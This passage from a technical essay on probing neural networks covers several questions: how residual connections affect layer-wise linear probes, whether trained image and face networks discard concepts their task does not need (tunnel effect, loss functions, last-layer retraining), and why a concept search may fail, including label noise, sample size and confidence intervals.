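A linear probe with weights w then gives the score w·a′ = w·a + w·F(a), leaving out the constant. If the block adds nothing in the direction of w, the second term is zero, and the same probe works equally well before and after the block. The concept can therefore be decoded from the later layer even though the block did nothing to produce it.

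*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) raises this objection for language models, where skip connections run through the whole network. The paper trains a probe at every layer, but then analyses the layer where the average score of the positive examples rises most steeply. It calls this the belief layer and treats it as the point where the model is building the concept. For toxic language, the belief layer was layer 22 of the 25 probed in Gemma-2-2B, where the probe's accuracy was 90.0%, and layer 14 in a smaller Llama 3.2 model, where it was 90.9%.

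In the stethoscope example at the start, a similar rule applied to accuracy would select block 3, where accuracy jumps by 21 points, even though it is 15 points higher at block 6. Block 3 would be a poor place to detect stethoscopes but a good place to study how the network builds up its representation of them. The rule also requires scores to be comparable across layers. But each layer has its own probe, and a probe with larger weights gives larger scores even if it separates the images no better.

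Looking only for the single steepest rise may also oversimplify how a network forms a concept. Henry (2026) argues in *The Concept Allocation Zone* that language models form concepts gradually over a continuous range of layers, and that the layer with the best separation is only one of them. In the post *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, he reports that measurements on 34 models often gave curves with several peaks. He also describes regions that standard methods miss but that were causally active in 93–100% of the trials in which he removed the concept. If such curves are common, selecting one peak or one rise leaves out part of the process. These figures are Henry's own and cover only language models.

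The same reasoning applies to a ResNet-50, but over shorter distances. Its four stages contain 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Within a stage, most blocks add to their input and pass the sum through a rectifier. The input is never negative, so it passes through unchanged wherever a block adds nothing. A concept formed early in the third stage can therefore stay decodable for several blocks without being computed again.

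At the start of the second, third and fourth stages, the skip connection shrinks the feature maps by applying a filter to one position in four, and it mixes the channels into twice as many new ones. Nothing passes through unchanged, so a concept survives only if the trained weights preserve it. A steep rise in a probe's accuracy at one of these points may not mean that the block has formed anything new, because a probe on averaged channels has twice as many inputs there, which could raise its accuracy on its own. In AlexNet and VGG, which have no skip connections, every layer has to recompute what it passes on, so the objection is much weaker.

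Within a stage, a researcher can test directly whether a concept is carried forward by training a probe at one block and running it on the next block's activations. The probe can run without retraining because both blocks have the same number of channels. If it stays accurate, the concept has passed through in the same form. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the probe would also fail if the concept were intact but had changed direction. Henry reports that concept directions rotate from layer to layer in language models.

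Sweeps have a similar difficulty locating where a network loses information, because each probe depends on everything the network did up to that layer. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) isolates one layer at a time by training a decoder to reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from its output, so a poor reconstruction can be attributed to that layer alone. The method needs no labelled images, but it measures the loss of detail in general, which may not include the detail that distinguishes a stethoscope.

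### Using several layers at once

A researcher can also avoid choosing a layer by giving one classifier the activations of several. Together, the layers have no more mutual information with the concept than the earliest one has alone, but combining them can add a lot of usable information, as it does for the last two layers of the exclusive-or network.

| Activations given to a linear probe | Values for inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Usable information |
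|---|---|---|
| Second layer: the count n | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 bits |
| Third layer: "at least one", t | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.31 bits |
| Both layers | (0,0), (1,1), (1,1), (2,1) | 1 bit |

The combination 2t − n is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, so a linear probe on both layers classifies every input correctly.

The network itself cannot do the same, however, because the layers after the third receive only t, which is the same whether one input is active or two. The combined probe therefore shows that someone who records both layers can recover the concept, but not that the rest of the network could. The difference is smaller in networks that preserve earlier activations. Skip connections could carry the count past the third layer in a separate channel. In a DenseNet, each layer within a block receives the outputs of all the earlier ones, so a probe that combines those layers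 uses the same activations that the next layer receives.

Combining layers also makes a probe more likely to overfit. Even if each channel is averaged to a single number, a probe on all 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 has 15,104 weights, and the researcher may have only 60 concept images. *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (2025), by Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, includes five types of probe, one of which addresses this. It is a small neural network with ten hidden units and a penalty that pushes its less useful weights toward zero. A selection procedure goes through a set of layers, ranks their units by each unit's largest weight, and keeps a subset, which can include units from several layers. The other four types each use a single layer.

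The selected units also show which layers the probe relied on, but this is weak evidence about where the concept is, particularly in a residual network. If three neighbouring blocks carry the same signal, one copy is enough for the probe, so the penalty favours dropping the other two. Small differences in the training images can determine which block remains.

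## Do trained networks discard concepts their task does not need?

Inspecting earlier layers is worth the extra work only if networks lose concepts on the way to the output. Neural collapse suggests that they can, and i-RevNet shows that a network can classify well without losing them. Experiments on ordinary networks seem to conflict. In face-recognition networks, information about head angle fades in the last layer, while in a model of object recognition, an object's pose becomes easier to decode toward the output.

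### Training on one feature out of three

The most direct test is to train a network on images with several independent features, but have it classify only one of them. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used images of single objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Each AlexNet or ResNet-50 learned to classify one of these features, choosing from seven options, while the other two varied independently. Hermann and Lampinen then froze the networks and trained linear probes for all three features on the late layers. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

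Training made it easier to decode the feature that the network had to name, unless the probes could already decode it perfectly. Training made the other two features harder to decode, but the probes still identified them more often than chance. The networks therefore lost only some of the information they didn't need.

"Harder" here means harder than in an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Such networks preserve a lot of information about their input. In the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, colour was perfectly decodable, shape was less decodable, and texture was the least. In a second set of images, Hermann and Lampinen drew large letters made of small copies of another letter. Probes on the same untrained layer identified the large letter and the small one more than 60% of the time, where chance was 4.3%.

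A layer sweep without this baseline can mislead. In the untrained AlexNet, accuracy fell from the last convolutional layer through the fully connected layers. Suppose a probe for stethoscopes reaches 80% at a middle layer and 65% at the last hidden layer. If an untrained copy of the network gives 78% and 63%, the architecture explains the drop. If the copy gives 78% and 76%, training has removed some of the information about stethoscopes from the last hidden layer.

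The size of the loss in these AlexNets may not be typical. Hermann and Lampinen narrowed the fully connected layers in proportion to the number of classes, so for the coloured shapes these layers had 29 units each instead of the standard 4,096. A layer that narrow has little room for features the task doesn't need. However, the ResNet-50s, which kept their usual 2,048 channels before the output, showed the same pattern.

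### When an easier cue is available

A useful concept can also become harder to decode during training if another feature predicts the answer equally well. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on images in which shape and colour each predicted the correct answer perfectly. Colour was then almost perfectly decodable from the trained network, and shape much less so. In two of the three layers they examined, shape was even harder to decode than in the untrained network. When shape and texture both predicted the answer, shape was easier to decode than texture. In each pair, training favoured the feature that had been easier to decode before training.

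In a further experiment, one feature always predicted the right answer and a second agreed with it only some of the time. Making the second feature agree more often hardly changed how much training suppressed it. At 90% agreement, but not at lower levels, it was slightly easier to decode than in the untrained network. A stethoscope that appears on half of the physicians might therefore be suppressed as much as an irrelevant object if something else in the photograph already identified the physicians. Real photographs rarely contain a perfect cue, though, and a network that still makes mistakes could make fewer by using stethoscopes as well.

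Some concepts that are hard to decode from a trained network were probably never computed by it. Hermann and Lampinen trained small fully connected networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The label depended on an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract, and on a hard one, the exclusive-or of two inputs. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. Even when the easy one matched it only 80% of the time, the networks relied more on the easy one, and the hard feature was difficult to decode from the last hidden layer. A probe with 64 hidden units did only slightly better than a linear one. The hard feature had not been decodable before training either, so the networks had most likely never computed it. Moving a linear probe to an earlier layer helps only if that layer has computed the concept.

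### Head angle, age and sex in face networks

Hermann and Lampinen's images are artificial, and their networks learned only a handful of classes. Face-recognition networks are a more realistic case, because they learn to distinguish thousands of people using only identity labels. Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, examined two of them, a ResNet-101 and an Inception-ResNet. Using photographs and video frames of 3,531 people, they measured how much the activations reveal about sex, age and yaw (how far the head is turned left or right).

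Their measure, which they call expressivity, comes from a small neural network that takes in the activations and a value for the attribute. The network learns to distinguish true pairs from pairs in which the value belongs to another image. The better it does this, the higher the estimate, which is a lower bound on the mutual information. For yaw in the ResNet-101, they also trained an ordinary linear regression.

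| Layer, in order toward the output | Activations used | Estimated information about yaw | Error of linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer with 14 × 14 maps | 2,156 | 1.36 | 11.42 |
| Convolutional layer with 7 × 7 maps | 2,057 | 1.48 | 8.64 |
| Last pooling layer | 2,048 | 1.23 | 11.57 |
| Fully connected layer after pooling | 512 | 0.59 | 11.65 |

Both measures rank the layers in the same order, which Dhar and colleagues take as support for their estimate. But the main loss appears at a different point in each. The estimate halves between pooling and the fully connected layer, while the regression error hardly changes there and rises most between the 7 × 7 maps and pooling. Pooling averages away the positions of the eyes and nose in the frame, which would hurt a linear method if head angle shows mainly in those positions.

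The regression could hide a loss of information about yaw late in the network, because the errors in the first three rows are probably too high. Those rows have about 2,000 inputs, and a regression with that many inputs and only 3,000 training images usually overfits badly. The last row has only 512 inputs, so it overfits less. In the convolutional layers, the researchers also used only 11 of 1,024 channels and 42 of 2,048, chosen at random, so the complete layers may contain considerably more information about yaw than the table suggests.

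Following one layer through training avoids both problems, because the number of inputs stays the same. In the fully connected layer of the ResNet-101, the estimate for yaw fell from 1.13 after 25,000 training steps to 0.59 after 200,000, and the regression error rose from 9.40 to 11.65. This is good evidence that learning to recognise people removed information about head angle from that layer, or at least made it harder to extract. The regression error for age barely changed, from 8.06 after 50,000 steps to 8.11 after 200,000.

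The difference between yaw and age makes sense if the network compresses the photographs of each person. Let A be an attribute and K the person in the photograph. The variance of A splits into two parts:

Var(A) = Var(E[A|K]) + E[Var(A|K)]

The term Var(E[A|K]) measures how much people's averages differ from one another, and E[Var(A|K)] measures how much A varies among photographs of the same person. If a layer gave all photographs of a person identical activations, the best possible guess for A would be that person's average. The share of the variance that a classifier could still explain would be

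Var(E[A|K]) / Var(A)

Sex doesn't change between photographs of the same person, so differences between people account for all of its variance. Suppose people's average ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, and the ages in one person's photographs have a standard deviation of 2 years. Differences between people then account for 225/229, or 98%, of the variance in age. If people's average yaw (the head's left-right angle) has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the yaw in each person's photographs has a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the share for yaw is 25/425, or 6%.

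Real networks do not reach this extreme, and Dhar and colleagues tested on a different collection of photographs from the one used in training. Still, the formula predicts their result at the last layer of both networks, where yaw had the lowest estimate of the three attributes. Age had the highest, and they point out that most photographs of each person date from a short period, so age partly identifies the person. Comparisons between attributes are less reliable than comparisons over time, because sex has only two values and can carry at most one bit. Another network also supplied all the labels for yaw, sex and age, and its mistakes may depend on the appearance of particular faces.

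Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, report that concepts survive much better. They predicted attributes from the hidden layers of face-identification networks and reached more than 96% accuracy for gender, eyeglasses and hats, using a single unit for each. Networks trained specifically on these attributes did less than three percentage points better. Gender fits the formula, and so do eyeglasses if their owners wear them in most photographs. Hats are a better test of whether networks keep concepts they don't need, because people take them off. But 96% accuracy means little if only one photograph in twenty shows a hat, because always guessing "no hat" would then be 95% accurate.

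*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* reports a similar result for a vision transformer trained to recognise individual gorillas. Linear probes could tell the sex and age group of gorillas that the network had never seen, with scores of up to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. Probes had scored similarly before this training, so the network kept these concepts, although the direction for sex in the final layer changed almost completely. Sex is the same in every photograph of a gorilla, so this test provides little evidence about concepts that vary among images of one individual.

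### Position and pose in object recognition

Head angle is a kind of pose, so the face results appear to contradict *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream* (Hong, Yamins and colleagues, 2016). The ventral stream is the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Hong and colleagues used linear decoders to recover properties that don't determine what an object is, including its position, size and pose. The decoders recovered these properties better from later areas than from earlier ones, and a layered network model of vision showed the same pattern.

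These results concern usable information, which can grow from one stage to the next even though total information cannot. Dhar and colleagues' table also shows a rise, with yaw easier to decode from the 7 × 7 maps than from the 14 × 14 maps, before falling in later layers. A study that stops before the last few layers could easily report only the rise.

Brains also use vision for more than recognition. An animal needs to know where an object is and which way it faces to pick it up, so it is useful for a brain area that helps with recognition to preserve position and pose. A network that only names objects has no such use for this information, so the brain data are weak evidence about what its last hidden layer preserves.

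Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, scanned two monkeys looking at striped patterns tilted one way or the other. Decoders identified the tilt about 66% of the time from the first visual area and about 60% of the time from the last area of the ventral stream, where chance is 50%. In the late areas, the parts that responded similarly to faces, bodies and objects carried more information about tilt than the parts that responded much more strongly to one category. They report the same pattern in several convolutional networks. A concept the task doesn't need may therefore remain in units that are not specialised for any class, and an inspection limited to the units most important for a class could miss it.

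### The tunnel

In these experiments the networks had to name either people or a few simple features. Recognising classes of object that a network never learned is a harder test. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected networks, VGG-19s and ResNet-34s on small photographs and placed linear probes at every layer. The probes almost matched the network's final accuracy well before the output, at layer 7 of 19 in a VGG-19 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel.

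The tunnel adds little to accuracy on the original classes but compresses the activations. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this compression by counting the directions in which a layer's activations have at least a thousandth of the variance found in the direction of greatest variance. The count fell to about ten, the number of classes, in the fully connected network and the VGG-19, but stayed higher in the ResNet-34. A concept could remain in a direction that the count leaves out, because the cut-off excludes any direction in which the activations spread less than about 3% as widely as in the widest one.

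Masarczyk and colleagues therefore also tested the layers on new classes. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, then used linear probes to distinguish ten of the 100 finer classes in CIFAR-100, a related collection. In most of their experiments, probe accuracy on the new classes peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell inside the tunnel. Inspecting only the last hidden layer would have underestimated how well earlier layers could separate those classes.

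In another experiment, they trained a VGG-19 on five classes from CIFAR-10, reaching 92% accuracy, and then on the other five, after which accuracy on the first five was about 51%. They next retrained a linear classifier on the original images of the first five classes. It reached 74.4% when attached to the extractor, but only 56.1% when the activations also passed through a tunnel from the first round of training. That tunnel had been trained on these same five classes, but it still made them much harder to separate once the extractor had changed.

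### Class separation and the training loss

How much the last hidden layer compresses its input also depends on the training loss. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each. They measured class separation as

R² = 1 − d₁/d₂

where d₁ is the average distance between images of the same class in the last hidden layer and d₂ is the average distance between any two images. If images of a class are 0.3 apart on average and all images are 0.5 apart, R² is 0.4. It reaches 1 when every class has shrunk to a point. They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer to recognise the classes of other datasets, such as models of car, types of food, and breeds of cat and dog.

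| Training loss | Accuracy on ImageNet | Class separation R² | Cars | Food | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (standard) | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 74.6% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 72.7% | 92.9% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 68.1% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 62.0% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 39.8% | 84.7% |

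All five losses give nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but the accuracy on cars falls by three quarters from the first row to the last. ImageNet has a few broad classes of car, such as convertible and minivan, so a network trained on it can do its task without distinguishing one manufacturer's convertible from another's. Losing this distinction seems very similar to merging "stethoscope" into "medical instrument". Even with squared error, the car models are not completely merged, since the accuracy of 15.3% is still far above chance for 196 models.

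A different loss function might change a network in many ways besides class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues used only one, cosine softmax, and varied one of its settings. As class separation rose from 0.236 to 0.770, accuracy on cars fell from 62.9% to 25.7%. This makes it much more likely that separation itself, or something closely tied to it, causes the loss of detail.

The choice of loss mainly affected the last few blocks of the network, and activations in earlier blocks were similar across losses. When the researchers retrained the entire network on cars, accuracy was above 91% with every loss, but this is only weak evidence about the frozen layers, since retraining can build new features. The standard softmax loss produced the least separation of the nine losses, so most ordinary image networks should lose less than the lower rows of the table suggest.

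### Retraining only the last layer

Replacing a network's final linear layer could not correct the network if the last hidden layer routinely discarded what the task didn't strictly need. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) claims in its title that retraining this layer is enough to correct a reliance on misleading cues. For example, a network trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water, may rely on the water and fail on a duck in a field. The method freezes everything up to the last hidden layer and retrains the final layer on images in which the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

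Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, tested how much information the last hidden layer preserves by training linear classifiers at eight points in ResNets and comparing the last hidden layer with earlier ones. For datasets with groups such as waterbirds on land, they report accuracy on the worst-performing group.

On the bird photographs, the outcome depended on the images used to train the classifier. With the original images, in which the background is a misleading cue, worst-group accuracy was 79.4% at the last hidden layer and 87.1% at the best earlier layer. With images from the changed distribution, it was 93.9% at the last hidden layer and 94.0% at the layer before it. The information about the birds was therefore still linearly decodable from the last hidden layer, and the classifier trained on the original images did worse there because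 the background was an easier cue to use.

The results of the same comparison are less reassuring on other datasets. On MultiCelebA, which contains celebrity photographs with several misleading cues, the best earlier layer led by 25.2 percentage points when the classifiers learned from the original images and by 6.3 when they learned from plenty of images from the changed distribution. On coloured handwritten digits, where colour predicts the digit during training but not afterwards, the lead was still 16.8 points with plenty of such images. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks represent shape more weakly when colour predicts the same label. Uselis and Oh report similar findings with nonlinear classifiers and after controlling for the number of activations, so the gap does not seem to come from a change in the information's form or from the larger size of earlier layers.

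These leads may be slightly too large. In the comparisons with plenty of images, the researchers used the whole validation set to train the classifiers, so they appear to have picked the best layer with hindsight. The experiments are also an imperfect test of unneeded concepts, because the network was supposed to learn the type of bird or the shape of a digit. Concepts that play no part in the labels could fare worse.

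The number of images available to train the new classifier also matters. When Uselis and Oh used at most 3% of the images from the changed distribution, the earlier layers' lead grew from 6.3 to 27.0 points on MultiCelebA, and it was 5.7 points on the bird photographs. A researcher with 30 pictures of stethoscopes is closer to this case than to one with plenty of images.

### Unfamiliar images and unneeded concepts

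In many of these experiments, the classes are new to the network and the photographs also differ from those used in training. *Layer by layer, module by module*, a 2026 study of pretrained vision transformers, used linear probes on a range of image-classification datasets. It concludes that the difference between the original and the new images is the primary cause of the decline in later layers. Where the difference is large, the best place for a probe is in the activations of a block's feedforward part, not at the block's output.

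This conclusion does not carry over directly to convolutional networks. A standard vision transformer has the same number of activations after every block and does not pool its feature maps between blocks, so two possible causes of loss are missing. Uselis and Oh tested both types of network on three of the same datasets, and the transformers lost much less. With plenty of images, the best earlier layer of a ResNet outperformed the last hidden layer by 16.8, 6.3 and 1.6 points. For the transformers, the differences were 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points.

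Convolutional networks also show losses that unfamiliar photographs cannot explain. Hermann and Lampinen trained their probes on the same kind of artificial images as the networks, and the unneeded features still faded. Kornblith and colleagues' pet and car photographs both come from outside ImageNet, but 25 of the 37 pet breeds are also ImageNet classes. In the experiment that varied a single setting, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points on pets, compared with 37.2 on cars. The small drop on pets, despite the unfamiliar photographs, suggests that the network had mainly lost distinctions it did not need.

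Unfamiliar images can still add to the loss of information about a concept. Uselis and Oh tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with noisy and otherwise damaged versions of its images. Although the classes were the same, classifiers on earlier layers performed better. A researcher who applies concept images from a search engine to a network trained on hospital scans would face both problems, since the images would be unfamiliar and the network may have discarded concepts its task didn't need.

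### When loss is likely

The clearest sign that a network may discard a concept is that the concept varies among images of the same class. Head angle faded in the face networks, while age and sex, which barely vary among photographs of one person, lasted much better. Consistent with this, Bíla and Farkaš report in *In Search of Meaning* that concepts shared by particular digits became easier to classify toward the output in a pilot study on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits.

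Networks are also more likely to discard concepts when their task has few or coarse classes. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on all or only some of a dataset's classes and recorded where the tunnel began, which they defined as the layer where accuracy reached 95% of its final value.

| Network and dataset | 30% of classes | 50% of classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 6 | 7 | 7 |
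| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| ResNet-34, CINIC-10 (10 classes) | 9 | 9 | 17 |

In every row, the tunnel starts earlier with fewer classes, but often by only a layer or two. The larger difference is in the ResNet-34, where the start moves from layer 21 with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to layer 30 with thirty of the finer classes in CIFAR-100. Adding the other seventy moves it by just one more layer. How fine the distinctions are may therefore matter more than how many classes there are, although the datasets also differ in other ways. Masarczyk and colleagues also trained networks on different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and probed them for the classes of CIFAR-10. With more training classes, accuracy dropped at a later layer.

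In the fully connected networks, the tunnel began at the fourth layer regardless of total depth, so a network that is large for its task has more layers after the point where unneeded distinctions start to fade. ResNets had shorter tunnels than VGG-19, which suggests that skip connections may help to preserve concepts, but the two designs also differ in other ways.

The effect of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, is harder to assess. If the copies change an image's colours but keep its label, the network learns that colour shouldn't affect the answer, so it might lose information about colour. Kornblith and colleagues found that augmentation improved accuracy without changing class separation much. But class separation describes the overall spread of each class, and a network could lose colour information while that spread stays about the same. Testing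 this would require decoding the altered property from networks trained with and without augmentation.

Pooling may discard concepts that depend on position or arrangement. Dhar and colleagues' regression error rose around the last pooling layer, which suggests such a loss, although two other blocks also lie between the measurements. In untrained ResNet-50s, by contrast, Hermann and Lampinen's probes for letters scored about 25% before pooling and only slightly less after it. The few experiments with more powerful probes have not recovered much, but those probes were small compared with the rest of a network, so using a copy of the later layers as a probe might still recover more.

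The job-title network will probably keep the concept of a stethoscope if most physicians wear one and the list of jobs includes close alternatives, such as pharmacist, that a white coat alone cannot rule out. It is more likely to discard the concept if the list has only a few broad categories, if coats and hospital beds already identify the medical ones, or if only some physicians wear a stethoscope. It is most likely to discard the direction a person is facing, because that varies within every job and helps to predict none of them. The layers just before the tunnel are a better place to look for such a concept than the last hidden layer, though the experiments suggest that some trace will often remain even in the last hidden layer.

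## What a failed search shows and what it does not

Trained networks often keep some trace of a concept that is unnecessary for their task, so a search that finds nothing at any layer needs an explanation. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili take this to mean that the concept is too complex for the network to detect.

The final test in such a search leaves very little of the trained network unchanged. Suppose the classifier is attached after the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 and has the same architecture as the rest of the network. That layer's 9,408 filter weights stay fixed, and about 23.5 million others are retrained. This is close to training a new network on the concept images, starting from the old weights.

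Suppose each layer is tested with a classifier that has the same architecture as the network's remaining layers. With unlimited images and perfect training, the classifier's best accuracy would never rise toward the output, so failure at the earliest layer would imply failure at every layer. It would mean that no choice of weights for the remaining layers can detect the concept. The result would probably be much the same for a network trained on dog breeds as for one trained on job titles, since image networks tend to learn similar edge and colour filters in their first layer. It would therefore show what the architecture can learn, but little about what this particular network has learned.

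Real searches have few images and imperfect training, so a failed one cannot show that the concept is too complex for the architecture. For example, a ResNet-50 learns to recognise "stethoscope", one of ImageNet's thousand classes, from roughly a thousand labelled photographs, so that concept is not too complex for it. A researcher who retrains 23.5 million weights on 30 photographs with stethoscopes and 30 without might still get an accuracy near 50%.

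Tests nearer the output reveal more about the trained network. If a late layer already separates stethoscopes from other objects, a small classifier should need only a few images to learn to detect stethoscopes. Failure there suggests that training did not produce or preserve an easily extracted representation of the concept. Failure at the first layer adds only that the researcher couldn't use these images to teach the concept to the rest of the architecture.

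### Other causes of failure

A search can fail because the concept is too complex or because of problems with the images, the training or the threshold. Each of these problems has a test that helps to isolate it.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent labels | Two people label the same images independently | They often disagree |
| Too few examples | Retrain with more and more images and plot the accuracy (a learning curve) | Accuracy is still rising at the largest number |
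| Poor optimisation | Retrain from other starting weights and with other settings | Some runs do much better |
| Detail lost when the image is shrunk | Train a stronger model on the same shrunken images, then on the originals | It fails on the shrunken images and succeeds on the originals |
| Concept images unlike the network's usual input | Repeat the test with concept images from the same source as the network's training images | Accuracy rises |
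| Threshold set too high | Compare the accuracy and its margin of error with chance | Accuracy is below the threshold but clearly above chance |

Labels can be inconsistent because the concept is vague. One person may count a tube sticking out of a pocket as a stethoscope and another may not. If two people each mislabel 10% of the images independently, they agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²).

Ribeiro and colleagues found serious errors in CUB, a widely used collection of bird photographs labelled with attributes such as a yellow belly. They relabelled a sample for 11 attributes, counting an attribute as present only if it was visible in the photograph. In this sample, 18.2% of the original labels were wrong, and 93.4% of the errors marked an attribute as present when it wasn't. Since the sample had equal numbers of "present" and "absent" labels for each attribute, about a third of the images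 labelled "present" did not show the attribute.

Probes that used the original labels were 13.1% less accurate, in relative terms, than probes that used the corrected ones. Flipping 20% of the training labels at random reduced accuracy by only 9.3%, although the damage grew quickly above 30%. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the difference to the one-sided errors in the original labels. But they also appear to have tested those probes on the original labels, and wrong test labels lower the measured accuracy by themselves. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, a classifier with true accuracy a will score

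a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.9 and e = 0.18, the score is about 76%, so the probes may have learned the attributes better than the figures suggest. A researcher with limited time should check the held-out labels first.

People also miss more concepts when they have to label many at once. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*) asked some of them to mark which concepts from a list were present in an image. These participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8 entries, and 56.8% when it had 32.

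### How many images, and from where

Ribeiro and colleagues also measured learning curves for eight image networks and five kinds of probe. They distinguished relevant concepts, which can help infer the class, from non-relevant ones. For relevant concepts, accuracy began to level off at about 200 training images. With 250 images, the probes reached 97.3% of their highest measured accuracy on average. Non-relevant concepts needed more images, and the probes still did significantly worse on them.

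A stethoscope is probably relevant to predicting job titles, but 60 images would be well below the point where the curves levelled off. For shoe colour, a few hundred might not be enough. The evidence on non-relevant concepts is narrower because it comes from only two of the six datasets, traffic signs and artificial pictures of trains. The researchers counted every concept in the other four as relevant.

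How accuracy changes as images are added matters more than any fixed number. If accuracy rises from 56% with 30 images to 61% with 60, 67% with 120 and 72% with 240, the researcher should collect more images before reporting a failure. If it stays between 50% and 52% throughout, a modest number of additional images is unlikely to help, and another cause is more plausible.

A large number of activations seems to be less of a problem for probes than one might expect. When Ribeiro and colleagues enlarged two kinds of network without changing their task accuracy much, probe accuracy rose slightly, by 1.8% at the largest sizes. Probes with a penalty on their weights also tended to do better than those without one, so a failed probe is worth repeating with a stronger penalty.

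A classifier that is itself a neural network has more settings that can go wrong. One check is to run the same procedure, with the same number of images, on something the inspected network certainly detects, such as one of its own classes. If the classifier can't learn to separate "physician" from other jobs at a layer, its failure on "stethoscope" there isn't evidence about whether the layer represents stethoscopes.

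The concept may also have disappeared before the image entered the network. If a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the tube of a stethoscope is 40 pixels thick, shrinking the photograph to 224 pixels leaves a line about two pixels thick. No layer can recover detail that the shrunken image lacks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) describe how to estimate the upper limit on a probe's accuracy by training a dedicated model to predict the concept directly from the input. They warn that this may take about as much data as training the original network. For stethoscopes, showing people the shrunken photographs would be an easier first check.

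The source of the concept images can matter as much as their number. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained concept vectors for the same network on two collections of photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. They compared the two vectors for each of 32 concepts that could be detected reasonably well in both collections. The vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The researchers suspect that this is because the collections differ. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

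This result is about explanations that changed rather than searches that failed, but a classifier that depends so heavily on its collection may well do badly on photographs from elsewhere. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using concept images that resemble the network's training images. The training images themselves may be suitable, since Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on new images when they trained probes on images the network had already seen. They could test this only on traffic signs and artificial trains, where the networks classified 98% to 99% of new images correctly. The result might differ for a network that responds very differently to training images and new ones.

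### When a low accuracy is weak evidence

Suppose a classifier gets 30 of 50 held-out images right, half of which show the concept. Its accuracy is 60%, and a researcher with a threshold of 70% would record a failure. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of test images. With p = 0.6 and n = 50, this gives 0.6 ± 0.136, or roughly 46% to 74%. The interval includes chance, but it also includes accuracies that most researchers would consider useful.

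A score of 30 out of 50 hardly distinguishes coin-toss guessing from a true accuracy of 70%. Guessing would get at least 30 right about 10% of the time, and a 70% accurate classifier would get 30 or fewer right about 8% of the time.

With 400 test images, an accuracy of 60% would have a confidence interval of about 55% to 65%. This is above chance but below the 70% threshold, so "weakly decodable" would describe the result better than "absent". An accuracy of 52% would have an interval of about 47% to 57%, which would be reasonable evidence against a strong signal that this classifier could use.

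These intervals cover only the variation due to the choice of test images. Another set of training images would produce a different classifier, so the researcher should also repeat the training with different images. Ribeiro and colleagues averaged every result over five repetitions with different training and test images.

### Concepts harder to learn than classes

Calling a concept "too complex" suggests that a network learns simple parts first and then combines them into classes. If so, a network that recognises bathrooms should recognise bathtubs even more easily. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers for concepts on the features of a ResNet-18 and comparing the results with trained networks' performance on the classes.

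They measured learnability with average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with the concept above images without it. Some concepts are much rarer than others, so they adjusted the scores as if each concept and class were equally common.

| Dataset | Median score for concepts | Median score for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and Places365 classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB bird attributes and bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

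The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%. An existing explanation method named toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door as its most important concepts, and all five scored lower, from 39.9% for toilet to 9.6% for screen door. For each of ten randomly chosen classes, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the class itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn.

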